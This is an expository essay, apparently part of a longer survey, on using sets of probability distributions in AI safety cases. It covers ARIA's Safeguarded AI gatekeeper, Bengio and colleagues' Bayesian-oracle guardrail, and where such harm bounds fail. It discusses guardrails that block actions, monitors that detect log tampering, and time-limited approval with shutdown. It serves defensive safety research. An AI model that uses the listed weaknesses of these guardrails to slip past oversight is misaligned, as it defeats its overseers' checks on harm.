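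This reply assumes that the algorithm follows a sensible policy for the hypothesis it has chosen. Under the hypothesis that cuts may happen on any day, "test after every day without a cut" and "never test" have the same guaranteed loss, because in the worst case there is a cut every day. The algorithm could therefore choose either. A tie-breaking rule could favour policies that also do well outside the worst case, but such a rule is hard to state in general because a test that is pointless under one more specific hypothesis may be useful under another.

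## Proposals to use sets of distributions in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some AI safety researchers want to base these arguments on proofs about a world model, so they have to decide how that model should treat unknown probabilities.

### What Guaranteed Safe AI asks of a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect of the AI system that matters to the safety specification. Where possible, the model should err towards allowing too many possible outcomes. Its scope and the uncertainty of each part should be explicit, so that people can audit it and software can monitor it while the system runs. They describe finding a satisfactory way to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty as a key challenge.

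In their formal definition, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation for each state and action. This set may contain a single distribution or be a credal set. Since each state and action has its own set, the definition resembles a robust MDP with an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set. The definition can't directly express hidden wear that links the plant's Normal and Degraded states. The engineers would have to make the amount of wear part of the state, which gives the correct 5.6% bound but turns a four-state model into one with infinitely many states.

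Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 1, the model is a black-box simulator produced by machine learning. At level 3, human experts have audited all of it, and at level 4, someone has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model and requires the system to meet its specification in every possible world, which amounts to using the largest credal set.

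People are especially hard to model. An accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI, and probably nobody could interpret it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing each person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the safety proof to hold for all of them.

Suppose the plant's controller always stops in Degraded, but an operator can overrule it and order a repair. With the L1 ball for Normal, the worst case was 5.64% without the operator. If the operator may overrule the controller every time, the worst case rises to 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 6.2%, which breaks the 6% limit. The plant passes if the operator overrules the controller at most 64% of the time, but someone then has to justify assuming that bound.

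### One structure for chance and unresolved choice

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds a programme to build a common language for such models. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only after a proof that the system meets its specification. One example specification is a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

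Dalrymple wanted the language to represent Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad". A monad is a construction from category theory that programmers use to chain together steps with uncertain results. It specifies what an uncertain result looks like, such as a set of distributions, and how to feed that result into the next step. The thesis named three candidates:

- The convex powerset of distributions monad, in which each result is a convex set of probability distributions.
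- A monad that Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli published in 2021, in which the probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than one. The missing probability represents a process that never finishes.
- The "homogeneous ultracontributions" of Kosoy and Appel, from their infra-Bayesian work.

According to Dalrymple, the last two are much the same structure, which two groups discovered independently.

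He includes Knightian uncertainty because some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability distribution. Suppose engineers know only that a pipe's radius is between 1 and 3 cm. If they treat all radii as equally likely, the chance that the radius is below 2 cm is 50%. If they treat all cross-sectional areas as equally likely, the chance is 37.5%.

### When the order of steps changes the result

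Combining the two kinds of uncertainty causes a problem that neither has alone. Suppose one of two valves develops a fault, each with probability 1/2, and a crew inspects one valve by an unknown rule. The plant fails if the crew inspects the valve without the fault. A programmer could write the fault and the inspection in either order.

| Order in the program | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Fault, then the crew's choice | 0 to 1 |
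| The crew's choice, then the fault | Exactly 1/2 |

In the first order, the monad allows the crew's choice to depend on which valve is faulty, even if the program doesn't specify that the crew can see the fault. Neither step uses the other's result, so a programmer would expect their order not to matter. Monads for which the order never matters are called commutative, and none of the three candidates is commutative.

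For a single plant, the modeller can find out what the crew sees and choose the right order. Choosing the order is harder when software combines models written by separate teams. If one team models a power grid and another models an epidemic, neither process comes first, but the combined bound can depend on which model the software runs first.

Participants in the programme's first workshop asked whether variable names could solve the problem. Liell-Cock and Staton, whose 2024 work Dalrymple and colleagues cite, answer this by naming each unresolved choice. If the crew's choice is called k, the model contains one distribution for each value of k, and the probability of failure is 1/2 for both values, in either order. A modeller who thinks the crew can see the fault must name two choices, one for each valve that could be faulty, and the probability of failure again ranges from 0 to 1.

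Names can also show that two parts of a model depend on the same unknown, such as the plant's wear. This tightens the bounds but makes the set non-rectangular, which requires more computation.

### What ARIA kept and what it dropped

Ammann published a second version of the thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The goal is still a framework that includes both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and models that progress from probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic". The goal no longer includes a single monad, and the thesis no longer lists any candidates.

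Ammann writes that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and verification because frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme expected. Dalrymple had earlier widened the machine-learning work to include estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit. The programme also gave up its goal of building international consensus around the gatekeeper because, according to Ammann, timely agreement had become less likely. It now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Much of what a world model describes in that field is software, whose behaviour engineers can often describe exactly, so the first applications may make little use of credal sets.

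The programme page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects and includes imprecise probability among the group's areas of expertise. None of the project titles mentions it, but several project leaders have worked on it or on related methods. Kosoy leads "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", and Staton leads "Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI". Alessandro Abate, who helped develop the scenario method for uncertain environments, leads a project on certifying AI agents.

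The theory projects are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. In August 2026, ARIA still described this as an intended output. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann's thesis reports no AI system with a bound proved over a set of distributions.

### A bound from cautious hypotheses

A different proposal starts from a Bayesian prior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that checks each action before an AI agent takes it. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world, each with a posterior probability. It uses the highest prediction of harm among the theories that are still plausible, rather than averaging the theories' predictions.

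Let P(i\*) be the prior probability of the true theory, and choose an error probability δ and a threshold α < δP(i\*). Rank the theories by posterior probability, and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

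The proof is a betting argument like the one behind confidence sequences. When the agent observes z, Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse of the true theory's posterior by

(average prediction of z over all theories) / (true probability of z)

The expected value of this ratio is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δP(i\*) is therefore at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the guardrail keeps the true theory, because the guardrail compares that posterior with a combined posterior that can't exceed 1.

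The theorem requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one with positive prior probability, and an α small enough for that prior. The observations do not have to be independent.

The new plant has a 20% chance of a flaw that raises its failure rate from 0.5% to 8%. With δ = 0.05, α can be 0.009. The guardrail's bound is 8%, which exceeds a 6% limit, so it blocks the plant. If supervised tests produce 43 runs without a failure, the guardrail drops the flaw theory and the bound falls to 0.5%. A flawed plant would pass 43 runs in a row only 2.8% of the time.

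Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent data, which uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. They prove that its bound is correct once there is enough data, but they don't show how much is enough. In the example, this rule switches to the 0.5% bound after only 18 successful runs, and a flawed plant would complete 18 successful runs 22% of the time.

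Considering the most cautious plausible theory can also help prevent tampering. Suppose that harm means an accident under one theory and an accident appearing in the log under another. The data cannot distinguish these theories while the log is accurate. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both, so it can block an action that would falsify the log for the first time, provided that tampering also counts as harm under the first theory.

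### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features increase the reward. There are 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely at the start. The agent plays up to 25 times, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. They ran 10,000 games for each setting.

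With α close to 0, the theorem's guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the theories, though sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

The theorem applies only at the cautious end of this range. With 1,024 equally likely theories, it guarantees nothing unless α is below 1/1,024, and 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. At larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated harm more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for safer actions. It usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

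Even a guardrail that used the true rule allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per play. If every play carried that risk, 93% of 25-play games would end in an explosion. Keeping the total risk per game below 6% would require a limit of about 0.25% per play. A proof about a whole policy limits the total risk directly.

### When no theory on the list is true

The theories the guardrail keeps define a credal set, and the bound is the upper probability of harm over that set. The guardrail can restore a theory if later evidence supports it, unlike a threshold rule that discards distributions permanently. There is also a proven limit on the chance that the guardrail ever excludes the true theory.

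This bound also differs from ordinary Bayesian prediction because it takes the maximum over theories. In an online discussion, Dalrymple, writing as davidad, makes a point like Ellsberg's with a twenty-sided die and a coin. A Bayesian will always rate the bet on the die as worse than a bet on at least one side of the coin, however many hypotheses they average over.

The bound can fail if the true theory is not on the list. Suppose the theories put a plant's failure rate at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5%, and the true rate is 2.4%. With enough independent runs, the posterior concentrates on 2%, the closest theory by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the bound settles at 2%, below the true rate. A credal set containing every rate from 1% to 5% gives a valid bound of 5%. A finer list would reduce the error, but each theory would have a smaller prior probability, so α would have to be smaller.

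Bengio and colleagues name partial theories as an open problem, because a full theory of all the evidence would be too large to compute with. Sets of distributions are a natural way to express partial theories, and the betting argument extends to them. The test uses a predictor fixed in advance and keeps every set with a member that gave the data at least δ times the probability the predictor gave it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test never removes a set that contains the true distribution. In the example, the set of all rates from 2% to 3% would pass.

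Unfortunately, the set that allows anything to happen would too, whatever the data, and its upper probability of harm is 1. The modeller has to leave that set out to get a useful bound, which again requires judging what is possible. Infra-Bayesian agents can give such a set a small weight instead, but a weighted average of worst cases does not bound the true probability of harm.

### Can a set be wide enough and still useful?

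One objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss themselves, is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. A credal set wide enough to contain the true distribution may also include, for every useful action, a distribution under which that action could end in disaster. Narrowing the set enough to certify an action may then exclude the true distribution.

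The first reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. The weakening can be severe, because the chances of error at each step add up. Meeting the thesis's limit of 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps would require the model's chance of being wrong to be below about 1 in 10 million per step. Including the uncertainty avoids overstating the guarantee, but the result may be too weak to justify using the system.

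Another reply is that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if they can predict the world well enough to do that, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This argument is somewhat persuasive for deliberate takeovers by an AI system, but less so for accidents, which need no plan. A proof also has to cover everything the system might do, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. And even if an AI system's own model were accurate enough, people might not be able to audit it.

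Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models to hidden assumptions, but it does not show that anyone can write down a set of distributions that is both true and useful for a given system.

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple partly accepted the objection when choosing early applications. Dalrymple wanted fields with a solid scientific understanding and adequate measurements, where small differences in starting conditions do not make predictions unreliable. The examples included electricity grids and supply chains.

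Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two further precautions. Software can monitor for signs that the world model is wrong and hand control to a backup system if it finds them. Operators can approve the AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period gives errors in the model less time to accumulate, but the safe mode needs its own safety argument. For example, a moving car has to reach somewhere safe before it stops, even though a plant may be able to shut down at once.
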